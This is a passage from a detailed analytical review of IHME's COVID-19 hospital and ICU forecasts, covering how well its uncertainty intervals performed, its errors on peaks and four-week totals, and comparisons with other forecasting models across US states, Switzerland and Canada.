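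In *Individual model forecasts can be misleading, but together they are useful*, a commentary on the study, Buckee and Johansson (2020) call a decrease in a forecast's uncertainty into the future a clear red flag. The narrowing was unreasonable here because the speed of the first wave's decline was one of the main unknowns, though some narrowing in absolute terms is reasonable for a count heading to zero.

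Chin and colleagues describe these later forecasts somewhat inconsistently. They write in the introduction that the point forecasts started to match the counts by early May, but in the results section that they were too low until early June. Both could be roughly true. A forecast that is always half the actual number is 2,000 beds too low when there are 4,000 patients but only 200 too low when there are 400, which looks like a small gap on a chart. The proportional error may still matter to a hospital deciding when to close a temporary unit.

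The forecasts were too high while New York was preparing for its peak and too low while it was deciding how quickly to scale back its emergency response. Averaging these opposite errors over the whole spring could make the forecasts look less biased than they were.

### Which number counts as observed

The study used intensive care counts from THE CITY, a New York news site. An official alternative is the New York State Department of Health's *New York Forward COVID-19 Daily Hospitalization Summary by Region (Archived)*, which gives the number of patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 in hospital and in intensive care by region and date.

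The choice of source can hardly affect the result for 1 April. Cuomo's figure for 4 April is consistent with about 3,000 patients on 1 April, and the true count would fall inside the intervals only if the reported count were wrong by thousands of patients. The source could matter more for May, when the numbers were smaller and including suspected cases or temporary units might change the size of the forecast error.

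*Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, a later IHME paper, gives New York's peak demand as 8,380 intensive care beds on 10 April and calls this "observed". That is 71% higher than the number of patients in intensive care at the peak, which was about 4,900. The first release's peak forecast of 7,667 beds was 1.6 times the patient count, but it would look only 9% too low if compared with IHME's later figure.

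Unmet need is unlikely to explain the gap, because that would mean about 3,500 people needed intensive care on the same day and didn't get it. More likely, IHME was still calculating intensive care use from deaths instead of counting patients. A test of the intervals has to use hospital counts, because testing them against IHME's later estimates would largely compare the model with itself.

### Replies and the published version

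Chin and colleagues published the paper in the European Journal of Epidemiology on 11 August 2020, six weeks after the date on the preprint. In the published abstract, they still call IHME's intensive care forecasts "highly inaccurate".

IHME does not appear to have published a reply, but *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* reports that IHME's team noticed the poor coverage of its first death intervals and changed them. Buckee and Johansson, who were not at IHME, largely accepted the study's findings. They were not surprised that models produced inaccurate forecasts when the data were so poor and so much about the virus was unknown, but they said the forecasts should have included these uncertainties.

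The study gives no coverage percentage for intensive care, so its result cannot be compared with the 45.7% of death counts that fell outside IHME's March intervals in New York. It is also limited to one state and one type of bed. New York had the country's largest outbreak, so errors there may not be typical of states with a few dozen patients.

### The missing test for other states

No one seems to have published a systematic study of how often IHME's hospital intervals contained the actual numbers across the states. Such figures exist for other COVID-19 hospital forecasts. For example, *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) reports that its model's 95% intervals contained the actual numbers 90% of the time, compared with about 69% and 70% for two ensembles.

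*Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models* (Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan, 2024) is the broadest test of IHME's hospital forecasts. It covers eight state waves but uses only the median forecasts, and the paper lists the lack of an uncertainty test as a limitation.

*Approximate Bayesian Computation for an Explicit-Duration Hidden Markov Model* came closer. It compares IHME's release of 15 January 2021 with daily counts in three states from 12 January to 11 February. Its coverage table leaves IHME out, although the lower and upper ends that IHME published are all one needs to calculate 95% coverage. But the paper does give the average absolute error of IHME's point forecast and of each end of its interval:

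| Beds | Average patients | Error of point forecast | Error of lower end | Error of upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, general wards | 1,142 | 1,066 | 543 | 1,755 |
| Utah, general wards | 273 | 333 | 143 | 578 |
| South Dakota, general wards | 103 | 72 | 7 | 166 |
| Massachusetts, intensive care | 393 | 104 | 16 | 258 |
| Utah, intensive care | 164 | 105 | 36 | 214 |
| South Dakota, intensive care | 35 | 18 | 4 | 46 |

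An absolute error does not show whether the lower end was above or below the count, but the other numbers make it possible to guess. IHME greatly overestimated ward patients in Massachusetts. If its forecast was too high every day, it averaged about 2,208 beds, and its upper end averaged about 2,897, or 1.31 times the forecast. The lower end then averaged either about 1,685, which is the forecast divided by 1.31, or about 598, which is the forecast divided by 3.7. An interval as lopsided as the second figure implies would be very odd, so the lower end was probably near 1,685, well above the actual average of 1,142.

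The same reasoning suggests that Utah's ward count was usually below the interval too. In South Dakota's wards and in intensive care in Massachusetts, the lower end of the interval was so close to the actual count that the count may have been inside on some days and outside on others. This evidence covers one release in three states, and the daily counts within each state are closely related. Still, as in New York on 1 April, the forecasts were too high and the actual numbers were near or below the bottom of the interval.

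IHME also seems to have still based its bed intervals on the uncertainty in deaths. On the same assumption that the forecasts were consistently too high, the upper ends of the intervals for Massachusetts were about 31% above the forecast for both ward and intensive care beds, and about 32% above it for deaths.

Later releases may have done better. By June 2022, IHME was including hospitalizations among the model's data, according to its *Data Release Information Sheet* (2022). A proper coverage study could determine whether this improved the intervals.

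Such a study could use the hospital projections described in IHME's *United States COVID-19 Hospital Needs and Death Projections 2020-2022* (2020), which cover all 50 states from March 2020 to December 2022 and include uncertainty intervals. The June 2022 files give a central value with lower and upper bounds for each day's total beds, intensive care beds, ventilators and admissions. They also give intervals for the dates of peak use, so the study could test timing as well as numbers. IHME's archived projections site was still online on 15 November 2026, according to the catalogue of MIDAS, a network of infectious disease modellers.

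HHS's *COVID-19 Reported Patient Impact and Hospital Capacity by State Timeseries (RAW)* can supply the actual numbers, with daily hospital data for each state from 1 January 2020. The early data are patchy, so the study would be most reliable from late 2020 onwards. New York's own series would fill part of the gap for the first wave.

The study would have to use IHME's reference scenario, which was its forecast of the most likely course, and exclude days for which IHME already had data. The release of 15 January 2021, for example, used deaths up to 11 January. Deaths in its file are whole numbers until then and fractions afterwards, which shows where the forecast begins.

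Such a test would also need several waves, because the states' misses within a wave are correlated. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier for deaths, five waves would give about as much information as 42 independent cases. That would be enough to distinguish 80% coverage from the intended 95%, but probably not 90% from 95%.

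## Accuracy on peaks and four-week totals

No one has measured the coverage of IHME's hospital intervals across the states, so the broadest evidence comes from two papers on the errors in its point forecasts. Kimberly Dautel and Ephraim Agyingi of the Rochester Institute of Technology wrote both with Pras Pathmanathan of the US Food and Drug Administration, which wants to anticipate shortages of ventilators and protective equipment. They concentrated on forecasts useful to planners, namely when a wave will peak, how high it will go, and how much care patients will need over the next four weeks. The first paper covers the spring and summer of 2020, and the second the following winter.

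### Scoring releases against a wave

*Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models* (Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan, 2023) considered the 33 models on the CDC's website. Only four groups had kept enough of their old state forecasts public, and of these only IHME had forecast hospital use as well as deaths. The paper therefore has no other group's hospital forecasts to compare with IHME's. IHME deserves some credit for keeping its old forecasts public, because nobody could check them otherwise.

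The method has four steps:

1. Choose the peak events. Dautel and colleagues looked for waves with a clear rise and fall. The seven-day average had to exceed 1,000 patients in hospital, or 50 deaths a day, and had to be below half its maximum both before and after the peak.
2. Estimate the true peak. They fitted a smooth curve to the noisy daily counts, which gave a range of dates that contains the true peak with 99% probability, and a similar range for its height.
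3. Fill the gaps between releases. If IHME published on Monday and again on Friday, Monday's release also counts for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, since it was the latest one a planner had.
4. Compare each day's release with the true peak, starting 40 days before it.

The error in the peak date is the average distance between the forecast date and the possible true dates. If the true peak was equally likely to be on 8, 10 or 12 April, a forecast of 10 April has an error of 1.3 days, even though it is the middle date. With this measure, no forecast can have an error of exactly zero.

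Dautel and colleagues also recorded how many days before the peak a model first predicted its date accurately, and how many days before the peak it became consistently accurate, meaning that every later release was accurate too. They counted a date as accurate if it fell within a window at least seven days wide. The distinction between first and consistent accuracy matters because a model whose predicted date keeps changing will probably be right at some point. If each of ten independent releases has a one in four chance of hitting the window, there is a 94% chance that at least one will hit it, but a planner could not have known which one to believe.

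For deaths, IHME often predicted the date or height of the peak accurately well in advance, but its later forecasts were less accurate. Only Youyang Gu's model was consistently accurate about the date ahead of the peak, and no model was consistently accurate about the height to any useful extent.

### Spring and summer 2020

The 12 hospital waves were in 11 states, two of them in Louisiana. Dautel and colleagues label two as spring waves and ten as summer waves, but three of the summer labels, for Colorado, Connecticut and Massachusetts, are probably wrong. The same table lists Massachusetts's wave of deaths as a spring wave, and Connecticut already had 1,464 patients in hospital on 9 April. The correct split is more likely five spring waves and seven summer ones. The labels don't affect the averages over all 12 waves, but errors in them would distort any comparison between the seasons.

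These are IHME's average scores, with the standard deviation across waves:

| | Occupancy (12 waves) | Deaths (10 waves) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error in 28-day totals | 0.89 ± 0.37 | 0.42 ± 0.12 |
| Releases before the peak that correctly placed it ahead | 86% ± 8% | 81% ± 13% |
| Releases after the peak that correctly placed it in the past | 49% ± 47% | 79% ± 34% |

The 28-day occupancy total is the sum of 28 daily patient counts, so a patient who stays for ten days counts ten times. It measures days of hospital care, not cumulative hospitalizations. An error of 0.89 means the forecast was off by 89% of the actual total.

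Some releases must have forecast more than twice the actual amount of care. A relative error above 1 means the forecast was that high, because a forecast that is too low has an error of at most 1, even if it predicts zero patients. If the average error in every wave had been between 0 and 1, with an overall mean of 0.89, the standard deviation could not have been more than about 0.33. It was 0.37, so the average error in at least one wave must have been above 1.

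The comparison with deaths is imperfect because at most four waves are in both lists. Still, the large gap fits the early evidence from New York, where IHME's hospital assumptions added a large error to a fairly good death forecast. IHME's error for deaths (0.42) was the third lowest of the four models, after Gu's (0.33) and Los Alamos's (0.38) and ahead of the University of Texas's (0.65).

IHME predicted the date of the hospital peak about as accurately as the date of the death peak, but its errors in the height of the hospital peak were larger and shrank less as the peak approached. For deaths, the average error in the height fell to about 20–25% just before the peak. An incorrect ratio of admissions to deaths would produce this difference, since more death reports do not correct the ratio.

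IHME scored 86% at recognizing that a hospital peak was still to come, but only 49% at recognizing that it had passed. A model that always forecast further growth would score 100% on the first test and 0% on the second, so these scores suggest that IHME tended to forecast peaks too late. The 49% average had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so in about half of the waves nearly every release must have shown that the peak had passed, while in the other half hardly any did. The second test covers only the 14 days after each peak, so each wave's score may depend on just a few releases.

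The choice of waves probably makes the forecasts look better than they were. Every test case had a real wave, so forecasts of waves that never came aren't counted. The 12 waves also leave out small states, and IHME's forecasts for some of them were many times too high in April. New York's spring wave, which produced IHME's best-known miss, is left out too.

### The winter of 2020–21

In their 2024 paper, Dautel and colleagues applied a modified version of the method to eight states where average occupancy had exceeded 5,000: Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas. More groups were by then forecasting hospital use and keeping their old releases public. Two models of occupancy and six of admissions had enough forecasts to test. The average errors in 28-day totals were these:

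| Forecast | Model | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | IHME | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| Occupancy | Columbia University | 0.42 ± 0.12 |
| Admissions | Covid-19 Simulator Consortium | 0.29 ± 0.12 |
| Admissions | Johns Hopkins, Infectious Disease Dynamics | 0.35 ± 0.17 |
| Admissions | Karlen Working Group | 0.39 ± 0.15 |
| Admissions | Georgia Institute of Technology | 0.49 ± 0.11 |
| Admissions | University of California, Los Angeles (five states) | 0.52 ± 0.14 |
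| Admissions | IHME | 0.59 ± 0.09 |

IHME had the lowest error in the table for occupancy and the highest for admissions. Its only competitor for occupancy was Columbia's model, which was not very strong. Dautel and colleagues used the version that assumed people would not reduce their contacts, which may have made it less accurate, and Columbia's releases from the last week before the peak greatly overestimated the peak's height.

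IHME's admissions forecasts were far too low in all eight states. Their relative error of 0.59 is smaller than the 0.89 for occupancy in the earlier waves, but it may be the worse error. If every forecast was too low, the average forecast was 41% of the actual number, which is off by a factor of about 2.4, while a forecast that is 89% too high is off by a factor of 1.9.

IHME forecast the winter occupancy peak less well than it forecast 28-day totals. On average, its forecasts put the peak too late and too high, varied greatly between states, and didn't improve as the peak approached. Across all the models, early releases typically missed the peak's date by two to four weeks and its height by about 50%.

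### How errors cancel

For the winter waves, Dautel and colleagues changed the error measure to distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low. This is useful to planners, since running out of beds is worse than having too many. But it also means that peaks forecast too early in some states and too late in others cancel in the average. They warn that this affects IHME's peak dates, where the average error was sometimes close to zero even though errors for individual states differed widely.

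The errors in 28-day totals can't cancel between states in this way. Models that forecast too few admissions still have positive errors in the table, so Dautel and colleagues must have ignored the sign before averaging. But errors from different weeks can cancel within a state's total. Suppose a state's average occupancy in four successive weeks is 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 5,000, and the forecast is 6,000, 5,000, 4,000 and 5,000. Both add up to 140,000 patient-days, so the error in the total is zero. But the forecast peak is two weeks early, and in the third week the state has 2,000 more patients than forecast. This may partly explain how IHME could do well on four-week totals and poorly on peaks.

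### Good occupancy forecasts with too few admissions

CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020), a web page from December of that year, lists the methods 11 groups used to forecast hospital admissions. IHME was the only one that calculated admissions from forecast deaths. Eight groups assumed that a certain fraction of infected people would go to hospital, and the other two used reported infections or hospital data.

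That can't explain why its occupancy forecasts were so much better, since as far as we know IHME derived those from deaths too. The difference has to come from a later step, possibly the length of stay. If hospitals admit 500 patients a day and each stays 8 days, 4,000 beds are occupied. A model with 59% too few admissions, or 205 a day, gives the same occupancy if its average stay is 19.5 days. For IHME's occupancy to be about right with so few admissions, its average stay would have to be about 2.4 times the actual average, or between 1.9 and 3 times if we allow for a 24% error in occupancy either way.

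Bregman and Gallagher (2020) of Epic Research pointed out in *Inpatient Lengths of Stay, Number of ICU Days Among COVID-19 Patients* that some of IHME's assumptions about hospital stays came from Wuhan. *COVID-19 length of hospital stay*, a review of 52 early studies, estimated a median stay of 14 days in China and 5 days in other countries.

But this is probably only part of the explanation. The stays IHME adopted in April 2020 averaged about ten days. If these were 2.4 times too long, the true average would be about four days. That is below even the review's median for countries outside China, and the average is normally higher than the median. Stays could explain the whole gap only if IHME had lengthened the stays it assumed after April.

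Alternatively, IHME may have adjusted its bed forecasts to match reported patient counts. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* describes a similar approach, in which a hospital model scales the admission rate until it reproduces current occupancy. Its occupancy forecasts then start from the right level even if the assumed length of stay is wrong, because the admission rate compensates for the error. If IHME adjusted only occupancy and left admissions as the death forecast implied, the two series need not have been consistent with each other.

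IHME's explanation of its revisions is compatible with this but too general to confirm it. In an FAQ last updated in October 2022, IHME wrote that its hospital estimates had changed because of new data on deaths and on how many patients needed beds. It also advised officials to keep comparing its projections with local hospital data, because it could not track bed counts in real time.

The admissions-per-death ratio may also have contributed. The cut to this ratio that Route Fifty reported in April 2020 lowered forecast admissions by 36% for a given number of deaths. If IHME's later cuts went too far, its winter admissions forecasts would have been too low. Its occupancy forecasts would have been too low by the same proportion unless longer stays or a separate adjustment made up for it.

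IHME had little opportunity to notice the error, because the Illinois peak had already passed by December 2020, when, according to the CDC, daily admissions for each state had only recently become public.

### Whether the forecasts improved

The average error in 28-day occupancy fell from 0.89 in the first paper to 0.24 in the second. It's tempting to conclude that IHME's hospital forecasts became almost four times as accurate, but much more than the model had changed:

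| | Spring and summer 2020 | Winter 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of wave | 1,000 patients | 5,000 patients |
| States | 11 | 8, of which only Arizona and Texas were in the first test |
| Hospital counts | COVID Tracking Project | HHS, confirmed patients only |
| IHME forecast tested | mean | median |

Relative errors tend to be smaller in larger waves because chance and reporting faults matter less. Better counts also reduce the measured error, since some of the apparent error in the spring may have come from the data. The averages may also cover different parts of each wave. Arizona and Texas would allow a fairer comparison, but the published averages don't separate them from the other states.

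The winter waves may also have been easier to forecast. Neither paper includes a simple baseline, such as assuming that occupancy will stay at today's level. That assumption gives a four-week total that is 31% too low if occupancy doubles steadily over the period, and 19% too low if it grows by half. IHME's average error of 24% is therefore respectable but may not be much better than assuming no change. A baseline would also show how hard it was to forecast the spring waves, when patient numbers could double in a week.

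There was probably some real improvement. The first test includes releases from before 5 April 2020, when IHME was still using 11.1 admissions per death, and correcting a ratio that far off must have helped. But in the 2023 paper, Dautel and colleagues found that only Gu's forecasts of peak deaths clearly became more accurate later in the pandemic. IHME's hospital forecasts had shown no such improvement by the summer, although the wrong season labels make this finding less certain.

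Good results in eight large states also may not hold elsewhere. IHME's 15 January 2021 release forecast about twice the actual number of general-ward patients in Massachusetts and Utah, which weren't in the winter test.

All eight winter peaks came before a major change to IHME's model, which had until then estimated past infections from deaths. In its briefing of 22 January 2021, four days after the last peak, IHME announced that it would also use cases, antibody surveys and, where available, hospital admissions. It explained that holiday delays had produced false dips and surges in reported cases and deaths, while American admissions data had no large delays.

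This change might have helped with the timing of peaks. By IHME's figures, people entered hospital about 11 days after infection and died about 24 days after infection, so a turn in the epidemic appears in deaths about 13 days later than in admissions. A model that relies on deaths could easily detect a peak late, as IHME's did on average that winter. But IHME said it had not changed how it projected from estimated infections, and neither paper tests whether the later releases were better.

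The same briefing casts some doubt on Murray's earlier suggestion that the excess beds arose because doctors became more selective about whom they admitted after the first weeks. IHME found that the share of infected people who went to hospital differed between places but had not changed substantially over time within each place. The error in the spring forecasts is therefore more likely to have come from IHME's ratio than from a change in medical practice.

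### The ventilator ratio

Dautel and colleagues separately tested how IHME converted intensive care patients into ventilators needed, which excludes any error in the forecast of patients. IHME had assumed in its March 2020 paper that 54% of intensive care patients would need a ventilator. Dautel and colleagues compared that percentage with the numbers of patients in intensive care and on ventilators that states reported to the COVID Tracking Project between April 2020 and March 2021.

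Averaged across states, the ratio of ventilated patients to intensive-care patients ranged from about 40% to 75% over the year. IHME's 54% was a reasonable middle value, but it could be far off on a given day. For 1,000 patients in intensive care, it gives 540 ventilators, which is 35% too many if the true ratio is 40% and 28% too few if it is 75%. Individual states varied more, and in a few the ratio exceeded 100% because some patients were on ventilators outside intensive care.

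IHME had raised its own estimate of the ratio to 85% on 5 April 2020, above the average for the whole period. Its earlier estimate was therefore closer for most of the year, although the higher one may have suited the worst weeks in New York. Dautel and colleagues recommend treating the ratio as uncertain and giving a range of ventilators instead of a single number. IHME's early intervals did not noticeably account for this uncertainty.

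### How large an interval these errors required

Both papers test only point forecasts, so their results don't show how often IHME's intervals contained the actual number. They do indicate how wide the intervals had to be to reflect the real uncertainty. Dautel and colleagues explained in 2023 that upper and lower limits for each day's patients don't show the uncertainty about the peak date.

Suppose the forecasts are too high as often as too low, and the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. The average relative error is then

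e^(*σ*²/2) · (2Φ(*σ*) − 1),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average error of 0.89 corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.86, and an error of 0.24 to about 0.29. A 95% interval has to extend 1.96 standard deviations either way on the log scale, which gives these results for four-week occupancy:

| Waves | Average error | 95% interval required |
|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2020 | 0.89 | forecast ÷ 5.4 to × 5.4 |
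| Winter 2020–21 | 0.24 | forecast ÷ 1.8 to × 1.8 |

The figure of 5.4 is rough. If a few extremely high forecasts account for much of the average, most errors were smaller than this calculation implies.

In April 2020, IHME's method gave an interval factor of about 3.3 for deaths two weeks ahead in a state with 20 days of data, and its intervals for beds had similar proportions. With errors as large as those in the first test, such intervals would have contained the actual total about 83% of the time. In January 2021, the upper limit for beds in Massachusetts was only about 31% above the forecast. If the intervals in the eight winter states were equally narrow, they would have contained the actual total about 64% of the time, close to the 59% that the Forecast Hub measured for IHME's death forecasts. The 83% and 64% figures are estimates from average errors, and actual coverage depends on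 the limits IHME published with each release.

The forecasts of winter admissions were too low in every state, so widening the interval equally in both directions would have been a poor remedy. The upper limit would have had to be about 2.4 times the forecast to reach the actual number in a typical case, and higher to cover the worse ones. Once the federal data were public, multiplying the forecasts by a factor based on recent admissions would have been much more useful than widening the interval.

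## Comparisons with other hospital models

Several research groups built models from local hospital counts, which IHME apparently did not use for its bed forecasts, and compared their results with IHME's published forecasts. Each group concluded that its own model was more accurate. Those conclusions warrant some skepticism, but the papers contain rare evidence about the uncertainty intervals in IHME's hospital forecasts, and in a few cases IHME did better than the new model.

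| Place | Period | Patients | Measure | IHME's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 28 days from 15 January 2021 | on and off ventilators | chart | missed the counts for much of the period |
| Massachusetts, South Dakota, Utah | 12 January to 11 February 2021 | general wards, intensive care, ventilators | average absolute error | error of each end |
| Switzerland | 20 November 2021 to February 2022 | daily admissions | chart | point forecasts only |
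| Canada | October 2020 to July 2021, one to four weeks ahead | all beds, intensive care | average percentage error | point forecasts only |

### One release in four states

Both American comparisons used IHME's release of 15 January 2021. In *A Bayesian susceptible-infectious-hospitalized-ventilated-recovered model*, Self, Huang and colleagues (2022) took a model they had designed for individual hospital systems and refitted it to South Carolina, because IHME forecast only whole states. They used reported cases, admissions, patient counts and mobile phone data up to 15 January. The number of patients fell outside IHME's 95% interval for much of the following four weeks. Self and colleagues concede that neither model was perfectly accurate. They show the result only in a chart, without error or coverage figures for either model.

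They do report coverage for their own model in two South Carolina hospital systems in the summer of 2020. Two weeks ahead, its 95% intervals contained 99% of the counts of patients off ventilators and 84% of the counts of patients on them. Coverage for patients on ventilators varied widely between forecasts, and the intervals of one June forecast contained the count on only 29% of days.

*Approximate Bayesian Computation for an Explicit-Duration Hidden Markov Model*, from a group at Tufts University, has figures for three more states. The Tufts model moves simulated patients between the general ward, intensive care and ventilators, and estimates lengths of stay from each state's daily counts. IHME's forecasts were too high in all three states. Its average error for general ward and intensive care patients combined was about 65% of the actual number in South Dakota, 76% in Massachusetts and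 100% in Utah.

Late detection of peaks can't easily explain this. Patient numbers had peaked in late November in South Dakota and in early January in Massachusetts, but in Utah they kept rising until late January. The way IHME converted death forecasts into bed forecasts probably contributed. Its ward forecasts were 93% too high in Massachusetts and 122% too high in Utah. If its death forecasts were also consistently too high, they were too high by about 32% in Massachusetts and 63% in Utah. IHME would then have assumed about 46% too many ward patients per death in Massachusetts and 36% too many in Utah. With errors this large, IHME also probably wasn't adjusting its bed forecasts to current patient counts, at least in these states.

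### How the tests favoured the new models

Researchers who introduce a model decide where, when and how to test it. Even if two models are equally accurate, each will do better on about half of all possible tests, and researchers are more likely to report the tests that their own model won. Dautel and colleagues, who had no model of their own to promote, found an average error of 24% in IHME's four-week occupancy totals for eight large states that winter, far below the 65% to 100% in the Tufts comparison. The choice of test clearly affects the measured error, though some of the difference may come from the size of the states and the use of a single release.

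The date was also unfavourable to IHME. The COVID Tracking Project's *Soaring death numbers and highly regional outbreaks*, published on 14 January, describes hospitalizations as still rising in the South and falling in the Midwest, so many states were near a turning point. Both comparisons tested a version of the model that IHME was about to overhaul. The forecasts for the four states came from one release, so they are closer to one independent test than to four.

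The new models also had more information than IHME's. Self and colleagues used data up to 15 January, while IHME's release used deaths only up to 11 January. The Tufts group gave its model the true number of admissions for every day of the test month, which no forecaster could have known at the time. The group acknowledges this and calls the comparison "more of a sanity check than a true comparison of equals".

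When the Tufts group added true admissions to a simple regression for Massachusetts, the regression's average error for ward patients fell from 931 to 278. The full model's error was 65. Forecasts of admissions that winter were wrong by 29% to 59% on average over four weeks. A 29% error in admissions lasting all month could shift the ward forecast by up to about 330 patients, five times the error the Tufts group reports for the full model.

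But the model needed the state's own patient counts as well as true admissions. When the group ran it with true admissions but with parameters from published statistics, its error for Massachusetts wards was 869, not much better than IHME's 1,066. Its error for intensive care was 294, nearly three times IHME's 104.

Different definitions may have widened the gap a little. The Tufts ward counts include only adults with confirmed COVID-19, whereas IHME forecast all the beds that COVID-19 patients would need. This difference matters less than it would have in April 2020, when including suspected cases could double a state's count. Self and colleagues note that by the time of the Tufts counts, hospitals were routinely testing anyone who arrived with symptoms.

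A comparison with IHME alone also can't show whether other published forecasts were better. In December 2020, 11 groups sent the CDC forecasts of national admissions on 11 January. These ranged from 6,800 to 28,000, so large errors were probably common that month.

### Against simpler forecasts

A fairer standard for IHME is a forecast that uses no information from the future. The Tufts paper includes two of these. One predicts the median count from the previous two months for every day, and the other extends a straight line through those two months. The table gives average absolute errors in patients:

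| | Average patients | IHME | Tufts model | Past median | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, wards | 1,142 | 1,066 | 65 | 211 | 931 |
| Massachusetts, intensive care | 393 | 104 | 16 | 74 | 187 |
| Massachusetts, ventilators | 249 | 26 | 34 | 80 | 103 |
| South Dakota, wards | 103 | 72 | 9 | 234 | 55 |
| South Dakota, intensive care | 35 | 18 | 4.5 | 55 | 5.8 |
| South Dakota, ventilators | 24 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 24 | 7.0 |
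| Utah, wards | 273 | 333 | 21 | 76 | 69 |
| Utah, intensive care | 164 | 105 | 18 | 42 | 34 |

IHME beat the past median in four of the eight rows and the straight line in three, but it beat both only for ventilators. Both comparison methods are crude, and neither was reliable. The median failed in South Dakota because patient numbers had fallen so much since November, and the straight line failed in Massachusetts because the rise had just ended.

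IHME's ward errors are too large for an unfair test to explain. During the test month, Massachusetts had between 694 and 1,474 ward patients. Forecasting any one number in that range for the whole month would have given an average error below 450, less than half of IHME's.

### Intervals that missed and intervals that worked

IHME did not publish a forecast for general wards. The Tufts group estimated one by subtracting IHME's forecast for intensive care beds from its forecast for all beds, and subtracted the lower and upper ends of the intervals in the same way. This method usually makes the resulting interval too narrow, because it assumes that both forecasts are wrong in the same direction and in proportion. The assumption is reasonable here, since IHME seems to have calculated both forecasts by scaling the same death forecast.

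If an end of the interval stayed on the same side of the count all month, its average error again shows roughly where it lay. For ventilators in Massachusetts, the lower end was about 249 − 41 = 208 and the upper end about 249 + 107 = 356, each a factor of 1.31 from a central value of 272. IHME's other intervals for Massachusetts had the same proportions, which suggests that the estimate is right.

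| | Average patients | Lower end | Forecast | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, wards | 273 | 416 | 606 | 851 |
| Utah, intensive care | 164 | 200 | 269 | 378 |
| Massachusetts, ventilators | 249 | 208 | 272 | 356 |
| South Dakota, ventilators | 24 | 17 | 28 | 44 |

In Utah, both intervals were probably above the actual number for most of the month, even though the ward interval was about 435 beds wide, more than the total number of ward patients. In Massachusetts, the ward interval was about 1,210 beds wide, around an average of 1,142 patients, and also did not contain the actual number. These intervals were too wide to help a hospital decide how many staff it needed, but moderately wider ones would still not have contained the actual numbers, because the main problem was the error in the central forecast.

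IHME's ventilator intervals probably contained the actual count on most days. In Massachusetts, IHME may have done better than the Tufts model, whose 95% interval for ventilators covered only 42% of days. The Tufts intervals were generally unreliable, covering 68% to 87% of days for wards but 97% to 100% for all intensive care patients.

IHME's success with ventilators seems to have come from two errors that offset each other. It forecast about 26% too many intensive care patients in Massachusetts, but its ventilator forecast was only about 55% of its intensive care forecast, when the actual share was 63%. South Dakota shows the same pattern, with about 53% forecast and an actual share of 68%. IHME had raised its assumed share to 85% in April 2020, and the Tufts paper still cites that figure. But a share of 85% would have produced a forecast of about 420 ventilators in Massachusetts, far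 above the upper end of IHME's interval, so by January 2021 IHME had probably returned to a share close to its original 54%.

### An accurate forecast for Switzerland

In *COVIDHunter* (2022), Alser, Kim and colleagues compared their model of the Swiss epidemic with IHME's and Imperial College London's. They made their forecast on 20 November 2021. COVIDHunter and the IHME model both put the peak of daily hospital admissions on 26 January 2022, at up to 160 a day, while the Imperial model put it about a month earlier. When the researchers checked the forecasts against official counts three months later, IHME's admissions forecast matched the counts and Imperial's was much too low.

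Alser and colleagues still classify IHME's forecast as inaccurate and call the match "implausible". They argue that the forecast should have missed because it assumed unchanged restrictions, but the Swiss authorities tightened them and the Omicron variant arrived. This is a reasonable argument that IHME was lucky. But if misses caused by wrong assumptions count against IHME, a match despite them should count in its favour. A hospital that relied on the forecast would have prepared for about the right number of admissions.

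COVIDHunter's own result is less credible because Alser and colleagues chose its settings after seeing the outcome. They used stricter restrictions than the model had estimated for November and assumed that true case numbers were double the model's basic estimate. By their own figures, tightening restrictions by half could lower the forecast by a factor of up to 3.9, and relaxing them by half could raise it by a factor of up to 5.5. With a range that wide, at least one curve was likely to fit. Even the version they chose predicted too many admissions after January.

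An earlier version of the paper, Alser, Kim and colleagues' *COVIDHunter* (2021), is much less favourable to IHME. It reports that IHME's hospitalization numbers were on average 5.33 times those from one setting of COVIDHunter, and describes IHME's estimates as late. But the IHME numbers came from its "no vaccine" scenario, not the reference scenario that IHME offered as its forecast, and the COVIDHunter setting assumed strict measures.

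The earlier paper may also have compared IHME's occupancy with Swiss daily admissions. Occupancy is several times higher than admissions and peaks later, which would explain both complaints. IHME's figures for deaths in the same comparison agreed well with the Swiss ones, so a large error in hospital patients alone is suspicious. The factor of 5.33 is therefore weak evidence about IHME's accuracy.

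### Three and four weeks ahead in Canada

Zhang, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Learning models for forecasting hospital resource utilization for COVID-19 patients in Canada*, trained a type of neural network to forecast the average number of patients in each of the next four weeks. They trained new networks every Friday for 40 weeks, using past patient numbers along with data on cases, deaths, mobility, weather and public policy. For the comparison with IHME, they retrained the networks on IHME's data for Canada. These were the more accurate point forecasts:

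| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospital beds | network | network | IHME | network |
| Intensive care beds | network | network | IHME | IHME |

Zhang and colleagues show IHME's errors only in a chart, and they conclude that their networks generally did better. The networks were clearly more accurate one and two weeks ahead, but IHME was more accurate in three of the four comparisons beyond that. Those three results go against the researchers' own model, so they are less likely to reflect how the researchers chose the test.

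Methods that start from the current patient count have a large advantage one week ahead, because most of next week's patients depend on infections that have already happened. A month ahead, the current count is much less informative, and it helps to model how the epidemic will develop. In the networks' main test, on Canadian hospital data, the average error rose from 6% one week ahead to 32% four weeks ahead for all beds, and from 8% to 27% for intensive care.

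Percentage errors penalize overestimates more heavily than underestimates, so the measure probably worked against IHME if its forecasts for Canada tended to be too high, as its forecasts for the American states were.

The choice of data may have helped IHME more. Zhang and colleagues treated IHME's own figures for past hospital use as the true numbers. Those figures may have been partly estimates from IHME's model, as its "observed" intensive care peak for New York seems to have been. If so, IHME's forecasts had an advantage they would not have had if they had been compared with hospital counts.

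## What hospital planners needed from the intervals

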